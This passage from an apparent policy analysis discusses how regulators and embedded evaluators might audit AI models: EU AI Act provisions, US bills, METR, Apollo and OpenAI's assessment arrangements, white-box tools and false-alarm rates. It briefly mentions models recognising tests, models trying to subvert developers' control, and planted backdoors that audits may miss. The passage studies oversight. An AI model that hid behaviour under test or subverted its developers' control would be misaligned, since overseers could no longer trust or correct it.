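The evaluation group Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that even complete access to a finished model is not enough. It points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Other risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Open weights help only with this last problem, by letting an auditor look for signs of that recognition in the activations.

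Casper and colleagues argued that auditors can do white-box audits without their own copy of the weights, answering the objection that each extra copy is another that could be stolen. Auditors could send programs to the developer's servers, much as researchers do with the National Deep Inference Fabric, or work on the developer's premises under confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors. Trade secrets are a harder problem, because an auditor who must protect them may be unable to publish the evidence for a conclusion.

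Neither objection applies to weights that are already public, but doubts about the tools apply to both open and closed models. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box audits have an advantage because they don't depend on a model's inner workings, so the same test can be used on every model. Dictionaries do depend on those workings, so an auditor would have to adapt them to Kimi K3, whose layers don't share an ordinary residual stream, and couldn't directly compare the results with those for Qwen.

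### The European Union

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act explicitly allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer obeys the Act, if the developer's documents don't settle the matter. The Office can also investigate "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations, and can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the interface through which programs use a model. The wording seems broad enough to include weights and activations, but it mentions neither, so a developer might dispute a request for them. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

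Article 92 gives academics and private auditors no access of their own, but they can influence when the Commission uses its powers under the article. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office to a model it suspects of posing a risk across the EU, and a company that builds on someone else's model can complain that the developer has broken the rules. A university group that found something worrying in Qwen with a few dollars' worth of dictionaries could take its evidence to the panel. For an open-weight model, cheap tools could replace the request for access to the model itself. The Commission would still need to demand documents under Article 91 to learn about training or the filters on the developer's own service.

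The EU AI Act requires less documentation from developers that publish their models. Most developers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation for the AI Office and supply information to companies that build on the model. Article 53 lifts both duties if the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use under a free and open-source licence. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The Act's preamble says that publishing the weights, architecture and usage information should count as ensuring a high level of transparency, though it acknowledges that an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data. But interpreting the weights requires someone to pay for computing and labels, and the exemption lets developers skip documents that could have helped an auditor interpret them.

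Not every model with downloadable weights qualifies. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude models whose licences require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses. Kimi K3 would probably not qualify, since companies need Moonshot's agreement to sell it as a service. Qwen3 has a standard open-source licence and should qualify.

The exemption also does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. By the earlier rule of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 8 billion parameters would reach the threshold only after training on about 200 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-R1, with 37 billion active parameters, would need 45 trillion, and DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion for the base model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 104 billion, would need only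 about 16 trillion. Most of the models that have public dictionaries are therefore small enough to avoid the strictest rules, while the largest open-weight models, which may be subject to them, have few dictionaries or none.

Developers of models with systemic risk can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders, as well as their own staff, evaluate a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or a search finds nobody suitable. Evaluation teams should get adequate access, which can include activations where appropriate. After release, signatories also give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, that version's written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code lists publishing the parameters as one way to give this access. The Next Web's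 *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes another provision, under which developers report to the AI Office on whether people can still monitor a model's reasoning. An outsider could check such a report for an open-weight model, but not for OpenAI's Astra, the closed model the article discusses.

Google, Mistral and Amazon, which all publish some open weights, signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. The Commission can still use Article 92 against a company that hasn't signed.

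Under the Act, developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, so by December 2026 it had held its enforcement powers for four months. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and the original DeepSeek-R1. The Act leaves much of the evaluation procedure, including how the Commission chooses its experts, to further rules.

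### The United States

American rules have focused on what developers publish about themselves. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sees a consensus forming around safety frameworks, documents in which companies explain how they will manage their models' risks. California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish one and to describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require them to let assessors see the weights.

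Three federal proposals would go further, though none is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, compares the act's revised version with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

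| Proposal | What it adds | What this suggests about inspection |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Depends on the access that evaluators get |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before the release of an advanced model | The regulator could demand evidence while it can still stop a release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for some unintended harm | The best position from which to see training data, staff and activations |

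A right to evaluate a model does not necessarily include access to its activations. An evaluator could test the model just by asking it questions, as CAISI did in its published tests of Chinese models. If Congress wants evaluators to use white-box tools, naming weights and activations in the law would be safer.

The FRONTIER Act might also exclude nearly all open-weight models. As introduced, it covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later substantial modifications, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office. That threshold is ten times the EU's. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model of late 2026, would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach it, so the Act would not cover the model unless Moonshot used an extraordinary amount of text or later training. Auditors would then have to rely entirely on low-cost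 tools, because no regulator would have a special power to request more access.

Congress is examining Chinese open-weight models separately, through an investigation into American companies that use them. Two House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, began it in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. By July they were investigating how the use of these models affects national security, cybersecurity and the economy (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). In a letter to the delivery company DoorDash, they accepted that companies have ordinary commercial reasons to use the models, such as competitive abilities, lower costs and greater customisation (quoted in House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use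 of Chinese AI*, 2026).

The chairmen reported on 20 November 2026. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, they called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. The Record mentions no recommendation to inspect the models' internals.

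A rule based on a model's country of origin is quick to apply and requires no inspection, so it doesn't depend on audits, which can't rule out a backdoor. But it treats Qwen3-8B, whose weights have been public since 2025, the same as a service that sends customers' data to China. It also gives a company that already uses a Chinese model no way to check its own version. An inspection could at least show whether slanted answers survive the company's further training, and whether the modified model writes less secure code for some customers than for others. Low-cost tools could supplement a ban by helping officials decide which existing uses to remove first.

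### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have chosen to give some outsiders more access to closed models than any current American law requires, but they can also withhold that access. In September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. Moonshot could not have kept the institute from examining Kimi K3 for long, because the company was about to publish the model's weights.

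Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This included the models' unedited written reasoning. Anthropic then gave a METR team broader access, which it described as "employee-like" when it announced the arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment and with its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

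METR's first report from this arrangement examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and studying records of computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. No tool for reading open weights could have replaced this access, because the estimate depended on the company's records and what its staff knew.

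According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list much of the evidence it had to leave out. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the full report, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused because the material could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, 4 December, and asked for a confidential copy within a week.

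OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company admits staff from four organisations, each with a separate task.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees tell it |
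| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, then its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run; sees intermediate versions and monitoring records |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks, unpaid; cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Activations, during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

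Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access, though Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

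Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has more careful terms on redaction. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain an essential part of the agreement.

Goodfire is the only one of the four whose main business is reading activations. Its researchers will use Goodfire's own platform to monitor and debug training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, since the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers and its stated aim is to help them improve safety. Helping to fix a model is useful to the public, but it is a different job from auditing the model and reporting on it. Goodfire's involvement still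 shows that a leading developer considers white-box tools worth using on its own models.

Assessors can learn this work on open-weight models. Goodfire built dictionaries for Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking before it entered OpenAI, and an assessor at Apollo or METR could plant a behaviour in a small Qwen model and practise finding it. Assessors can also use such exercises to measure how often a monitoring method fails, but not to learn whether OpenAI's training rewarded subversion or whether its staff acted on a warning. For the four closed-model assessments, low-cost tools are therefore useful mainly for training people and testing methods. They would supplement the assessments themselves if the developer let assessors run the same software on its models' activations.

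Evaluators have begun to propose stricter terms. In GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a team that includes Casper recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for taking serious concerns to someone with authority. The assessments would cover at least how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what permissions those agents have, and whether models behave as their developers intend. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators publicly try to verify or disprove each one. This approach would also suit open-weight models. If Alibaba claimed that Qwen gives the same answers about every government, for example, anyone could test the claim.

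### What an official finding would need

A researcher can publish a feature that is only suggestive, but an authority that fines a company or bans a model has to expect a challenge in court. American judges have a test for scientific evidence from the 1993 Supreme Court case *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. They ask, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method, how often it gives wrong results, and whether standards govern its use. A European court would apply different rules, but its judges could reasonably ask similar questions.

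Most white-box tools would do badly on the second one. AuditBench, for example, could not measure false alarms. Suppose a regulator screens 100 models, of which 10 hide something. A tool that finds half of the 10 and wrongly flags a tenth of the other 90 would produce 14 warnings, 5 of them correct. That evidence alone would not justify banning a model, but it would be a sensible reason to look further.

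Researchers could measure the false-alarm rate cheaply on open weights by training many small models on harmless text and giving them to the same investigators. If the investigators raised no false alarms on 30 harmless models, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. Showing that it is below about 1% would take around 300 harmless models with no false alarms. Mei and colleagues have already measured false alarms for their test of whether a service runs the published weights. A regulator could use their figure if it tested services under similar conditions.

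Findings also have to be repeatable. EconoTimes cites the view of Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. She was commenting on METR's place at Anthropic. Open weights have a clear advantage here because a second team can download the same file, run the same prompts and steer with the same direction, whereas nobody outside Anthropic and METR can recheck the redacted evidence. But rerunning the same calculations is not enough to confirm a feature. The second team should also train its own dictionary from different random values, write its own labels before seeing the first team's, and check that steering changes the answers as claimed. Jiralerspong and Bricken's "CCP alignment" feature, which recurred in every run, would pass at least part of this test, but their feature for the origins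 of COVID-19 would not.

The developer should have a chance to reply before the authority decides. Under the AI Act, the Commission must give a developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response before imposing a fine. A reply can correct mistakes and add information that the weights don't contain. For example, Alibaba's staff would know whether they had trained Qwen to avoid certain subjects, and the authority could ask them for supporting documents.

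OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's Code generally limits such delays to 30 business days. A delay achieves less with open weights, because the developer can repair its own service and release a new version but cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded. People using those copies may be better off with an early warning.

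An authority also needs people who can check models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in comments on a blueprint for governing advanced AI, warns that requiring CAISI to check models will be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools. The blueprint relies on private assessors, but the institute thinks a government team might be faster and more independent, since only about five companies are involved. That argument is weaker for open-weight models, which many more organisations publish and adapt.

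Salaries would cost far more than computing. Four months of work by Apollo's six people is two person-years, which would cost $400,000 if each earned $200,000 a year. That would buy 200,000 GPU-hours at $2 each, and a dictionary for one layer of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about 150 GPU-hours.

### Public computing and legal protection

The cost of GPU time is still an obstacle for auditors outside government and industry, and several governments offer researchers computing at public expense. The US National Science Foundation has run a pilot of a National AI Research Resource since January 2024, with computing time from agencies and companies, and a bill called the CREATE AI Act would make it permanent. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster named CalCompute. In Britain, researchers can apply to use Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 processors.

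These programmes were not designed for audits. They usually give each project an allowance of processor hours, but an auditor of a very large model needs many processors at once for a short time. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for Kimi K3, which is little more than 1% of Isambard-AI, but each auditor would have to load and configure the model before recording anything. A public body could do this more efficiently by keeping the leading open-weight models running for auditors to share. At $2 per processor-hour, running 64 processors would cost about $1.1 million a year. The public body would have to give access to researchers whose findings might embarrass the government that pays for it.

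Researchers also need to know that they won't be sued or lose their accounts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to take legal action against people who test their systems in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts. Signatories to the EU's Code make a similar promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who publish findings, as long as the evaluators follow rules on matters such as private data, public safety and the disclosure of vulnerabilities. In October 2024, however, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from copyright law for research on the trustworthiness of AI systems, partly because it thought the main obstacles came from the companies' control of their own services rather than from copyright law.

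Much of this protection matters less to someone who has downloaded a model, because they have no account to lose. But they need it when they compare the model with the company's service. For example, a company's terms of use might well forbid the decryption that Ablove and colleagues used to find the filters in Chinese chat services.

Licence terms are the other risk, such as Qwen-Scope's warning about harmful information and socialist core values. A legislature could declare such terms unenforceable against good-faith research, as many countries already do for contract terms that conflict with consumer law. It would also need to check that its own rules don't block audits. If Congress barred Chinese models from all federal contract work, as the House chairmen recommend, a university with a government contract to audit Qwen might have to stop, unless the ban exempted testing.
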